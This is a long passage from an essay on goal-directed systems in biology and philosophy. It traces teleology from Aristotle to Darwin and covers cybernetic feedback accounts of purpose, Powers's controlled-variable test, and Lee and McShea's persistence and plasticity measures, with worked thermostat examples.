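# Goal-directed systems in nature: telling optimisers from fixed mechanisms, and when talk of purpose is warranted

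## What separates a system with a goal from a fixed mechanism?

A goal-directed system is one whose activity aims at some outcome, which is its goal. The term does not imply a mind. Biologists often use this kind of language, saying that the heart is for pumping blood, that bacteria seek food, or that a salmon swims upriver to reach the stream where it hatched. Physics does not use such language. An astronomer works out where a planet will be next year from its present position and velocity and the forces acting on it, and learns nothing by adding that the planet is trying to get there. But hearts, bacteria and salmon are made of the same kinds of matter as planets and obey the same laws, and each can, at least in principle, be described entirely in terms of what its parts do to one another. What does talk of goals add to that description, and which systems should it be applied to?

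Teleology, from the Greek *telos*, "end", is the practice of explaining something by the end or purpose it serves. The practice is old, and biologists have never stopped using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) quotes William Harvey's 1616 statement that the heart's chief function is to pump blood through the arteries, alongside a zoologist's 1986 remark about the function of stotting, the stiff-legged leaping of gazelles when a predator is near.

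### How teleology fell into discredit

Much of the later discussion goes back to *Physics*, where Aristotle argues that the use of an animal's teeth is part of the explanation of their growth, its "final cause". He is answering the objection that teeth might be like rain. Rain falls because rising vapour cools and turns to water, and the corn grows as a result, but the rain does not fall in order to make the corn grow. Similarly, the front teeth might come up sharp and the molars broad from material necessity, and the animal might be able to eat with them only by coincidence. Aristotle replies that teeth regularly come up in this useful arrangement, and that coincidence cannot explain what happens regularly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality*, this kind of explanation makes no appeal to beliefs, desires or intentions.

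Plato had instead placed the purpose in a divine craftsman who made the world to a plan, and a Christian version of that idea was common among naturalists into the nineteenth century. Its best-known defender was the English clergyman William Paley, writing in 1802. The biologist Francisco Ayala recounts that, for Paley, the Creator gave birds wings to fly and humans kidneys to regulate the composition of their blood.

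Immanuel Kant took a more guarded view in *Critique of Judgment* (1790). He called it absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain, by natural laws that no intention had ordered, "how even a mere blade of grass is produced". This was a claim about human understanding, not an argument for a designer. Kant thought people cannot study organisms without thinking of them as made for a purpose, but that they add this purpose as a guide to inquiry rather than observe it in the organism. He allowed that a hidden mechanism in nature might produce organisms without any intention behind it.

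Charles Darwin described the mechanism of natural selection in 1859. Individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variations, and the variations that help their bearers survive and reproduce become more common. This supplies the regular connection Aristotle had asked for between the shape of teeth and the needs of the animal, without a craftsman. When Thomas Huxley first read the *Origin of Species*, he thought that teleology, as commonly understood, "had received its deathblow at Mr. Darwin's hands". Darwin's contemporaries disagreed about whether he had abolished teleology or made it respectable, and the dispute continues.

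Teleology persisted for several decades after his death. Vitalists such as the embryologist Hans Driesch and the philosopher Henri Bergson held that a special force, absent from dead matter, organises living things. In *The Idea of Teleology*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1992) attributes the popularity of orthogenesis, the theory that an inner drive pushes lineages along set paths, to a distaste for natural selection. Orthogenesis collapsed only in the 1940s, when palaeontologists and other evolutionists showed that the perfectly straight fossil sequences it predicted did not exist and that no genetic mechanism could produce them.

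Mayr had earlier given four reasons why biologists distrusted teleology. It seemed to need a vital force; it seemed to need causes that come after their effects; for both these reasons it looked incompatible with mechanistic explanation; and it attributed minds to things that have none. Backward causation is the most serious of these problems. If reaching the home stream explains why the salmon swims, a future event explains a present one. Worse, as the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the stream may have dried up, in which case the salmon is heading for something that no longer exists. We can avoid backward causation by saying that the cause is a present idea of the goal in the mind of the animal or its maker, but few biologists would accept that explanation for a bacterium or an embryo.

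### The coining of "teleonomy"

By the middle of the twentieth century, some biologists were so wary of implying purpose that they would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh thought this caution was misplaced. In a 1958 chapter on adaptation, he suggested calling end-directed systems "teleonomic", so that biologists could recognise end-directedness without treating the end as a cause.

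The philosopher Boris Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, argues that the core of the proposal is to separate description from explanation. An observer can see that a turtle crawls up the beach to lay eggs without having a theory of why turtles do this. Biologists must likewise identify an adaptation before they can explain it by natural selection, and if the explanation later fails, the description still stands. This seems right, and it is a better reason for the new word than Pittendrigh's. He wanted to get away from Aristotle, but Aristotle never treated final causes as efficient causes, the sources from which a change starts. The word was also not entirely new. Hennig found it in a 1937 article by the psychologist Floyd Allport, who wanted to describe people by what they seem to be trying to do, without supposing that a character trait inside them produces the behaviour.

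Other biologists gave the term other meanings. In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, a chapter published in 1966, George Williams used "teleonomy" for a branch of science in which biologists first ask what function any feature of an organism has. The molecular biologist Jacques Monod used it for the property, shared by all living things, of having a "project" of conserving and multiplying their kind. Mayr restricted "teleonomic" to processes guided by an evolved program, mostly a genetic one. His definition reintroduced an explanation into a word that Pittendrigh had meant to be only descriptive.

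### Fixed, self-correcting and searching systems

A process can reach an end that isn't its goal. Mayr's example is a rainstorm, which eventually stops. To see what else must be true of a system before its endpoint counts as its goal, it helps to distinguish three ways of working that ordinary talk of purpose tends to blur.

A fixed mechanism produces the same responses whether or not they bring about the outcome they usually serve. It can still be complex and respond to its surroundings. The knee-jerk reflex, for example, responds to a doctor's tap, but it works the same way whether or not the kick achieves anything. In *Adaptive Behavior and Learning*, the psychologist John Staddon observes that a set of built-in responses to common situations is enough for survival and reproduction in a simple niche, such as those of most nonsocial invertebrates. The animal uses innately coded signals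 to approach what is good for it and avoid what is bad. This works as long as the signals stay reliable.

A self-correcting system responds to its own results. A thermostat with a set point, or target temperature, of 20 degrees turns the heater on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. The switch alone is as fixed as the knee reflex, but the heater changes the same temperature that operates the switch, so a gap between the actual temperature and the set point triggers a correction that shrinks the gap. Engineers call this negative feedback, and in 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues proposed it as the scientific meaning of purpose. Negative feedback tends to give a system persistence and plasticity, which philosophers treat as marks of goal-directedness. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity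 is the tendency to reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes.

A thermostat, however, can respond to a cold room in only one way, by switching on the boiler. If the boiler breaks down, the switch stays on and the room stays cold. A searching system has several possible actions and some way of ranking them by their results. It may try them in turn and keep whichever works, or work out beforehand where each would lead, as a route-planning program does. If one action is blocked, it can switch to another, including one it has never used.

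An observer can mistake a fixed rule for planning when the rule suits the environment. *Portia*, a genus of hunting spiders, makes long detours around obstacles to reach its prey, losing sight of the prey on the way, and it appears to scan the ground before it sets out, as if searching through possible routes. Experiments that Okasha describes suggest that the spider follows a simpler rule. At each moment it steers by the presence or absence of horizontal lines in its field of view, and this happens to trace out the most direct route.

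### Optimising and having been optimised

An optimiser is a system that itself moves towards states that rank higher on some measure. Systems that search are the clearest examples, and a thermostat is a very narrow one if the measure is closeness to the set point. But this definition is loose enough to include a marble rolling down the side of a bowl, if the measure is lowness. Most people would want a further condition that excludes the marble, and much of the dispute about goals is over what that condition should be.

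A product of optimisation need not be an optimiser itself. An outside process, such as an engineer's trials or natural selection, can make a thing very good at a task without giving it any tendency to improve matters by itself. The lens of an eye, for example, focuses light very well but does not search for better ways to focus it. Okasha makes the related point that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

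The difference between a system with a goal and a fixed mechanism is harder to see in behaviour, but it shows when circumstances change. Williams gives two examples. An instinct to choose the sweetest fruit once led people to ripe and nutritious food, but now leads many of them to eat more candy than fruit. A female stickleback normally does well to accept the most active and red-bellied of her suitors, but the same preference makes her choose a grotesquely exaggerated model over a male of normal colour and proportions. Selection favoured both preferences because they brought a benefit, but neither preference adjusts when the benefit lies elsewhere. A person hunting through the cupboards for chocolate is searching for sweetness, and may search cleverly, even though selection shaped the taste because it led to nutrition. An organism can therefore optimise for something other than what selection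 optimised it for.

A good outcome does not show that any optimising took place. Williams insists that an effect counts as a function only when there is evidence that it arose by design, meaning natural selection, and not by chance. Under this rule, egg-laying can be the purpose of a turtle's trip up the beach, but suicide can't be the purpose of a lemming's plunge into the water. There are several competing theories of what exactly gives a trait a function.

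### Three settings in which biologists speak of goals

Some of the confusion arises because biologists attribute goals for different reasons in different lines of work. Okasha distinguishes three settings.

In the mid-twentieth-century debate about end-directed processes, to which Pittendrigh and Mayr belonged, the term covered processes as varied as embryo development, body temperature control, tissue repair and bird migration, because each reliably reaches a characteristic endpoint despite disturbances. Okasha doubts that such a mixed collection is a natural kind, since understanding how a tadpole turns into a frog doesn't help a biologist understand how a salmon finds its stream.

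Researchers who study animal behaviour use "goal-directed" much more strictly, for action that stems from an inner state that represents the goal and guides the animal because it represents it. They contrast such action with instinct and habit. In a test proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, a rat learns to press a lever for food and is then conditioned to dislike that food. If it keeps pressing regardless, the action is a habit. If the pressing depends on whether the rat currently wants the food, the action meets one of Dickinson's criteria for being goal-directed. He also required that the animal be sensitive to the causal link between its action and the reward, which Okasha and others think is too strict.

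The remaining setting is evolutionary biology, where researchers treat an organism as if it were a rational agent trying to maximise its fitness, roughly its success in passing on its genes. They say, for example, that female rats kill malformed pups because the mothers "know" the pups will not survive and do not "want" to waste resources on them. This explanation is about the advantage for which the behaviour evolved, and it leaves open what goes on in the rat. Read literally, it would be a psychological claim, and probably a false one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends such talk as a use of the intentional stance, his name for predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them.

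A single behaviour can therefore have a goal in one of these senses and lack one in another, so scientists who disagree about whether an animal has a goal may only be using the word differently. An insect flying towards light is goal-directed by the standards of Mayr's debate, but researchers in animal cognition treat it as a standard example of hardwired instinct, which they contrast with goal-directed action. If the light is a street lamp, the flight probably doesn't help the insect survive or reproduce, and an evolutionary biologist would have to call it a misfire. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers lay. An evolutionary biologist can explain why the habit spread by saying that the bee wants the queen's offspring reared instead, but Okasha judges the bee's nervous system too simple and its behaviour too rigid for it to really want this.

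### Five cases

Five examples, running from the plainly physical to the plainly animal, bring out where the proposed criteria for having a goal part company.

- A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after a nudge, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal.
- A thermostat holds a room near a set temperature by correcting departures from it, though an engineer chose the temperature.
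- A swimming bacterium makes its way towards food or oxygen with no nervous system at all.
- A digger wasp stocks a burrow with paralysed prey for her young, in a sequence of steps that writers on instinct often cite as blind routine.
- A rat presses a lever for food, and may do so from habit or because it wants what the lever brings.

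## Is error-correcting feedback enough for having a goal?

The idea that purpose is a matter of negative feedback came out of war work. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was unsuccessful, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between an actual state and an intended one. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth helped them extend the idea to animals, and *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed a single classification of behaviour for machines and organisms.

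### The 1943 classification

In their 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues classify behaviour using only what an observer records going into and coming out of an object. They leave its internal structure to a different kind of study, which they call "functional". They define behaviour as any change of an object in relation to its surroundings. Since that covers almost everything that happens, they narrow it down in four steps.

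1. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone is passive. So is the soaring flight of a bird, because the air supplies the energy.
2. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock fails this condition. Somebody designed it for a purpose, but its hands are not heading for any final state. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism passes.
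3. Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback. The torpedo corrects its course by signals from the target. A snake striking at a frog probably cannot do this, since the strike is over before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles.
4. Feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it, whereas a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes prediction of a second order, because the thrower has to foresee two paths.

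Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they argue that purpose is a plain fact in our own voluntary actions. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses the outcome, not which muscles contract or in what order.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by negative feedback. This definition avoids backward causation. A torpedo chasing a ship turns left because its sensors now register the ship on the left. The future collision does not cause the turn, and the explanation is just as good if the ship gets away. The paper needlessly obscures this point by saying that purposefulness is independent of causality altogether. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds the remark very odd. He thinks it most likely means that purpose belongs to the description of outward behaviour, and causes to the study of inner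 workings.

The best evidence in the paper is that some patients' movements fail in the same way as a feedback machine that corrects too strongly or too late. Such a machine overshoots the target, swings back and overshoots by more, oscillating in wider and wider arcs. Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients moved like this, and Rosenblueth recognised the description at once. People with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, show no obvious disturbance at rest, but when they carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. There is no particular reason to expect a fixed sequence of muscle commands to fail in this way, so the tremor is some evidence that a correcting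 loop guides the healthy movement.

### What feedback changes: a heated room

A small calculation shows how a feedback system differs from a fixed mechanism. Suppose someone wants a room at 20°C, and the room loses 1 unit of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. The temperature settles where the heat coming in equals the heat going out.

A heater with a fixed output of 15 units keeps the room 15 degrees warmer than the outside air, so the room is at 20°C when it is 5°C outside and at 15°C when it is 0°C outside.

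Now replace it with a heater that gives 4 units for every degree by which the room falls short of 20°C. Engineers call this proportional control, because the correction is proportional to the error. (An ordinary household thermostat is cruder, and only switches the heat on and off.) If *T* is the room temperature and *E* the temperature outside, the room settles where

*T* − *E* = 4 × (20 − *T*), which gives *T* = (80 + *E*) / 5.

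That is 17°C on the milder day and 16°C on the colder one.

| Outside temperature | Fixed heater, 15 units | Proportional control, 4 units per degree | Integral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 20°C | 17°C | 20°C |
| 0°C | 15°C | 16°C | 20°C |

On the milder day, the room with the fixed heater is exactly at the target temperature and the room with the feedback heater is three degrees off. Hitting the target once is therefore poor evidence of feedback. The two rooms differ in how much they respond to a change outside. When the outside temperature drops by five degrees, the room with the fixed heater cools by five degrees and the room with the feedback heater cools by one.

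The proportional heater never gets to 20°C because the error there would be zero, so the heater would give no heat and the room would cool. It runs only while there is an error. A stronger response makes that error smaller. With *k* units per degree, the fraction 1/(1 + *k*) of any disturbance gets through, so 30 units per degree would leave the room only about half a degree short on the milder day. But if there is a delay between the heater and the sensor, a very strong response can also cause swings like those of the cerebellar patient.

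Integral control removes the standing error by making the heat depend on the running total of the error over time. The total and the heat rise while the room is below 20°C and fall while it is above, so the heat can hold steady only when the error is zero. The heater settles at 15 units on the milder day and 20 units on the colder one, with the room at 20°C both times, although it contains no information about the weather or the walls. This assumes that the heater is powerful enough and that the total doesn't build up so fast that the room keeps overshooting.

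The proportional heater fits poorly with the 1943 definition, which makes a goal a final condition that the system reaches. An observer who recorded only the room's final temperature would say that the heater's goal was 17°C one day and 16°C the next. But the observer can find the heater's 20°C setting without inspecting its mechanism, by warming the room some other way and noting the temperature at which the heater stops giving heat.

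### Powers's test for the controlled variable

In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, the control theorist William Powers (1978) based an approach to behaviour on this kind of interference. His central claim is that control systems control what they sense, varying their output as needed. A heating system's output changes with the weather, for example, while the temperature at the sensor hardly moves. To find out what a system is controlling, then, we should look for a quantity that is steadier than we would expect without control.

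The experimenter guesses which variable the system controls, works out how far a disturbance would shift it if the system did nothing, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable shifts about that far, the guess was wrong. If it barely shifts, the experimenter must still show that the system's own action cancelled the disturbance, and that the system has to sense the variable to do this.

Powers measures the strength of control by the loop gain, which is the change in output per unit of input multiplied by the change in input per unit of output. For the proportional heater it is −4, and a fifth of each disturbance gets through. In Powers's experiments, a person used a stick to keep a bar of light steady on a screen while a computer pushed it up and down at random. The loop gain was typically at least 30 in size, so only about 3 per cent of the disturbance got through. In a task like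 this, nothing in the apparatus determines where the bar should stay. A subject could hold it above the centre mark just as well, so the experimenter has to persuade people to hold it in the required position. Powers concludes that the reference value is inside the person.

Powers applies the same equations to an animal that presses a lever for food. If a rat keeps its intake at two pellets a minute and each pellet takes 10 presses, it will press 20 times a minute. If the requirement rises to 20 presses per pellet, it should press 40 times a minute. If the experimenter then returns the requirement to 10 and adds one free pellet a minute, pressing should fall to 10 times a minute, and with two free pellets it should stop. Powers notes that experiments commonly show animals pressing faster when each pellet takes more presses and pressing less when free food arrives. He acknowledges that on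 extreme schedules the effort itself becomes a disturbance.

The method also guards against mistaking control for a fixed response. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, gives the example of a person holding an umbrella in the wind. The wind and the arm push the umbrella in opposite directions, and the person senses and controls its position. Recordings of the wind and the arm muscles would match closely, so a physiologist might wrongly infer that the nervous system turns wind into muscle contraction, much as a tap on the knee produces a kick. The match disappears once the person stops caring about the umbrella.

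Powers and Yin both think that Wiener misled psychologists. In his 1948 diagram of a control system, the reference value enters from the left, labelled "input". That label is reasonable for a thermostat, because a person sets the reference value by turning the dial. But psychologists mistook the arrow for a sensory stimulus, and so went back to treating a control system as a stimulus-response device.

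### Taylor's exchange with Rosenblueth and Wiener

Philosophers had objected to the 1943 account much earlier. *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) criticises its definitions, among other things. If behaviour is any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings, a motionless rock is behaving whenever something moves past it. The 1943 paper's definition of a goal also relies on the word "correlation", which the paper doesn't define. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated whenever they stand in some mutual relation. A roof tile that falls into the street ends up in a definite spatial relation to the pavement, and nothing in the definition prevents that from counting as a goal.

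Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year. In a passage that opens *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, they imagined a car following a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a driver or a mechanism is steering. They insisted that purpose must be recognisable from the nature of the act, without studying the inside of the thing that acts. Nahas points out that they also changed the classification to allow passive behaviour to be purposeful, and gave the movements of a compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples.

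Taylor granted that the reply had cleared up some difficulties, but he thought that purpose involves a desire and a belief, though perhaps an unconscious one. He also doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo that sinks a ship also burns its fuel, makes a noise and destroys itself, so its effects alone may not show which of them was the goal.

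Here Powers's test gives Rosenblueth and Wiener a better answer than they had in 1950. If we move the ship, the torpedo changes course to meet it, burning more or less fuel on the way. Fuel consumption is a side effect because nothing holds it steady. But the controlled quantity may not be the one we expected. If someone puts a candle next to a thermostat, the heating goes off and the room gets cold. The thermostat was controlling the temperature at its sensor, not the temperature of the room, which was the householder's goal. A decoy diverts a torpedo for the same reason. The test also can't show which of two quantities is controlled if an experimenter can't vary them separately.

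Taylor was right that watching an act once does not establish its goal. But an observer who is able to interfere can establish much more from outside than Taylor allowed.

### Missing goals and fast strikes

People also look for things that don't exist. If there is no Holy Grail, knights who seek it cannot be steering by signals from it, yet their search has a goal if anything does. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed this problem of the missing goal-object in 1959. Nahas finds an earlier version from 1918, in which someone hunts for a pin where there is none.

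The usual reply is to place the goal inside the system. A thermostat in a cold room is in a similar position to the knights, since no room at 20°C exists yet, but it can work out the error from its set point. This seems right but incomplete. The knights differ from the thermostat because they can't measure how far away the Grail is. They can only examine each cup they find and ride on if it is the wrong one, which is a search with a stopping rule and involves error only in a very weak sense. The reply also creates a problem, because two knights on the same road may be looking for different things. We then can't always recognise purpose from the act, and have to ask what sort of inner state could make the difference.

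The snake raises the opposite problem, since it has a real target and no feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues are inconsistent here, writing that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback but then describing the strike as purposeful behaviour without any. Nahas reconciles the two statements by distinguishing a signal that only starts the movement from signals that keep adjusting it. A single accurate strike already seems to be aimed at the frog, even though there might also be a feedback loop over a longer period, since a snake that misses can strike again. The snake aims the strike by setting its direction and distance beforehand, as a route-planning program picks its route before anyone has moved.

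Ernst Mayr concluded that feedback only improves the precision with which a system reaches its goal, and that what makes behaviour goal-directed is whatever initiates it, which he took to be an evolved program. This is persuasive for the snake but less so for the heaters. The proportional heater was less precise than the fixed one on the milder day, but it is the only one of the two for which 20°C is special. Without the engineer's intentions, nothing about a fixed output of 15 units ties it to 20°C rather than any other temperature. So feedback isn't necessary for having a goal, but where it exists it can determine what the goal is.

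### The five cases

The marble is harder to exclude than it looks, because near the bottom of a rounded bowl the force pushing it back is proportional to its distance from the centre, the same mathematical form as the proportional heater. In 1943 the marble failed at the first step because its behaviour is passive, but once Rosenblueth and Wiener had let in the compass, it is hard to see what kept the marble out of the purposeful class. *Goal-directed systems and the good*, by Bedau, examines several attempts to exclude it. One, by the philosopher Ernest Nagel, appeals to the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that throttles a steam engine when it runs too fast. If the governor is disconnected, the engine's speed no longer depends on the spread of the arms, which shows that the balance between them depended on how someone had put the system together. Bedau answers that smashing the bowl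 also stops the marble returning, and he concludes that a purely descriptive account will always leave out something about value. There does seem to be a difference between the two kinds of system, though. Cutting a thermostat's sensor wire stops the correction but leaves the heater, the fuel and the room as they were. In the bowl, the same slope would have to register the displacement and push the marble back, so there is no separate signal to cut. That is a reason to deny that the marble has feedback, but it relies on a fact about inner workings, which Rosenblueth and Wiener had said we should not need.

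Some critics object to the criterion because the thermostat meets it more clearly than anything else. Perry had considered thermostats in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, a generation before Wiener. He held that the thermostat's response offsets the change in temperature, but that it is meaningless to say the response occurs for the sake of offsetting it. Hans Jonas later complained that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out. Yin partly agrees, because the preferred temperature is the user's, whereas an organism's reference values are its own. A thermostat therefore has a goal in the sense that it corrects towards a definite outcome, but that outcome comes from its user.

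A swimming bacterium passes too, because its movement changes the concentrations it senses, and these change how it swims. The error is less obvious. If more food is always better, the bacterium has no set point to fall short of.

For the digger wasp, the answer depends on which part of her behaviour we test. She may well steer towards her burrow by continuously correcting her course, but feedback may not control how she stocks it. We can find out by removing some of the prey and seeing whether she replaces it.

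A rat pressing a lever for food passes the test for error-correcting feedback whether or not it wants the food. A rat that presses from habit still uses sight and touch to guide its paw to the lever, and it may still press less when it gets free pellets. Someone who looked only for feedback could not tell it apart from a rat that presses to get the food.

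## Can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour?

Feedback is part of how a system works, but a system can have a goal without it. In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers and biologists tried instead to identify goals from behaviour alone, regardless of what produces it. The biologist E. S. Russell listed rules that directed activity normally follows, reprinted in The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*. One is that "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it". If so, we should be able to detect a goal by varying the conditions and observing what stays the same, and perhaps also measure how strongly a system pursues it.

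### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must be able to modify its behaviour to suit its target. He later compared a chicken pecking at grain with a mechanical imitation. If the imitation looks realistic and we see each of them peck only once, we may not notice any difference. If we then move the grain, only the real chicken pecks in the new place.

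The philosopher Richard Braithwaite proposed plasticity as the criterion for goal-directedness in 1953, and Ernest Nagel combined it with persistence. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines a disturbance as something that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. A falcon is plastic because it heads for prey from anywhere in a field, and persistent because it changes course when the prey moves.

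Both properties were attractive because we can define them using only causes and outcomes. Nagel hoped to show that talk of goals is a convenient way of describing a certain kind of causal organisation. One of his examples was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, each at a rate that depends on how much water the blood contains.

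The standard counterexample is a marble in a bowl, which is both plastic and persistent. So is a pendulum that comes to rest after a gust of wind. Bedau considers two responses. We could accept that all such things have goals, but Nagel himself objected that the term would then apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing. A faulty system would also count as aiming at whatever wrong state it settled into. Alternatively, we could say that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. But then undiscovered organisms would have no goals, and a marble would acquire one as soon as somebody cared where it rolled.

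### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel preferred to add a condition about structure. The variables that govern a goal-directed system must be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that any value of one must, within limits, be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The position of a marble in a plain bowl fixes the force that pushes it back, so these two variables are not independent. Bedau tries several ways of specifying which variables must be independent in general, and finds a counterexample to each.

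If a system counts as goal-directed whenever any two variables govern its behaviour, then a pendulum hanging from a rubber band is goal-directed, because its swing depends on gravity and on the length of the band, which changes with air temperature. Most real pendulums also change length slightly with temperature.

Requiring two independent *restoring* forces would exclude the rubber band and keep the kidneys and muscles, but it would also include a steel pendulum bob with a magnet underneath it, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to the centre. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated as well would exclude the pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, because each responds to the water in the blood and not to the other.

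Requiring the disturbance and the correction to be independent has the opposite fault. It would exclude most genuine cases, because a goal-directed system that works well matches its correction to the disturbance. Nagel's final version makes an exception for a balance that the system itself brings about, as a steam engine's governor does. Bedau's reply about the smashed bowl is an objection to this version.

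Each of Bedau's examples defeats only one wording of the condition, so they do not support his conclusion that every such condition must fail. Unlike a thermostat, none of his pendulums has a separate signal that we could cut. But we have to look inside the system to find that signal, so the examples count heavily against a criterion that uses behaviour alone.

Nagel thought it an open question whether the modern distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis. In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes quotes him on physics before Newton, when people regarded even falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed.

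### Lee and McShea's measures

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, postponed defining goal-directedness. They took systems that people generally agree are goal-directed and asked how persistent and how plastic each one is.

Their measure of persistence is how much more often than chance an entity moves towards its goal:

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

*N* is the number of moves observed, and *G* is the number that brought the entity closer to the goal. *R* is the probability that an entity moving at random would get closer on a given move, which depends on any walls and on the rules of movement. Subtracting *R* removes the share of moves towards the goal expected by chance, and dividing by 1 − *R* scales the result so that random movement scores 0 and getting closer on every move scores 1. On an open line, *R* is one half and the formula reduces to 2*G*/*N*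 − 1. In a corner where every possible move leads towards the goal, *R* is 1 and *P* has no value, because an entity aiming for the goal would move in the same way as one with no alternative.

Plasticity is *Q* = 1/*S*, where *S* is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of path length to the goal against starting distance for many journeys. An entity that always goes straight to the goal has a slope and a plasticity of 1. If every extra centimetre of starting distance adds two centimetres of path, *Q* is 0.5. Nagel had asked only whether a system can reach the goal from different starting points. Lee and McShea point out that even a random walker eventually does so on an unbounded line or plane.

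Lee and McShea first applied the measures to recordings of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in a narrow channel. The channel connected a reservoir of a chemical attractant to a reservoir without any, so the concentration rose steadily from one end to the other. The bacteria swam in straight runs broken by random turns, and the runs were longer when they swam towards higher concentrations. Lee and McShea divided the channel into bands and classified each half-second of movement as towards the richer end or away from it. In most bands *P* was about 0.04, meaning that about 52 moves in 100 were towards the attractant.

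This bias is too small to see by watching one bacterium, but it is unlikely to be luck. About 25,000 moves began in each of the main bands, and *P* was positive in all nine bands between the two ends on each of the three days of recording. The end bands had odd values, about −0.01 and 0.16, probably because tracks there were more likely to run off camera and be discarded as too short.

The second experiment used one person and a metal plate with a grid of 17 by 9 points, about 2.5 centimetres apart. Lee and McShea hid a heat source under the plate. In each of 40 runs, the subject tried to find it with one fingertip, starting from the centre and moving along the grid lines. On average the subject began to feel the heat about four grid steps from the source.

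| Who and where | Moves towards the goal | *R* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, a middle band of the channel | 14,329 of 27,560 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Person, 3 to 4 steps from the heat | 85 of 120 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Person, 8 to 9 steps from the heat | 19 of 38 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The bacteria, however, scored higher than the person on plasticity. The person's path grew by 5.67 steps for each extra step of starting distance, so *Q* was only 0.18. For the bacteria, Lee and McShea drew an arbitrary goal line across the channel and got a *Q* of 0.71, or 0.50 when they moved the line closer to the richer end.

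Lee and McShea conclude from this that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and has at least two partly independent components. They also offer a thought experiment in which a man always has the goal in mind but approaches it in tiny zigzags, while a woman mostly dawdles but now and then strides straight towards it. He is persistent without being plastic, and she is the reverse. The thought experiment supports their conclusion better than the data do, because the two experiments that produced the data are so different that Lee and McShea decline to rank the person against the bacterium.

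The bacterial plasticity scores are also the weakest results. They include only bacteria that reached the line during the recording. Lee and McShea doubt that this biased the slope, but a time limit should exclude more long paths from distant starts than from near ones, making the bacteria look more plastic than they are. The line also has no significance for a bacterium, which can find more attractant by swimming past it.

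A deeper limitation is that *P* can be low when someone has a goal but doesn't know where it is, because *P* measures how well movements track the goal, and that depends on the information available. Beyond about four steps, the person had no heat to follow, so they searched, sometimes at random and sometimes by covering new ground and keeping away from the edges. Their persistence was much lower there, although they were trying to find the heat the whole time.

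Lee and McShea set no value of *P* or *Q* above which a system has a goal. An observer has to decide what the goal is and know where it is before counting moves. The measures also assume that the entity responds in the same way throughout and that the goal attracts rather than repels, so they can't handle a rabbit running from a fox.

Lee and McShea leave open the possibility that someone will eventually find a threshold, or a critical combination of the two scores, that distinguishes systems with goals. The marble example makes this unlikely. When a marble is released in a bowl of thick syrup, every move takes it closer to the bottom by the shortest route, so it scores 1 on both measures. The bacterium scores 0.04 for persistence, so any minimum score low enough to include it would also include the marble.

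### Fields that direct from outside

Some theorists accept this and include the marble. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, count a ball in a bowl as minimally goal-directed. In their "field theory", a larger physical structure surrounds a goal-directed entity and directs it. A sea turtle, for example, uses the Earth's magnetic field to find the beach where it hatched. Wherever the turtle starts, and however far it drifts, the field can guide it back on course, which explains both plasticity and persistence.

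Babcock and McShea use "field" much more broadly than physicists do. They count the sloping side of a bowl as a solid field. They also count the mosquito population of the Alaskan Arctic as a field, because it directs caribou herds, which often move to escape mosquitoes, towards places with fewer insects. McShea extends the idea to evolving lineages, with their ecology as the field.

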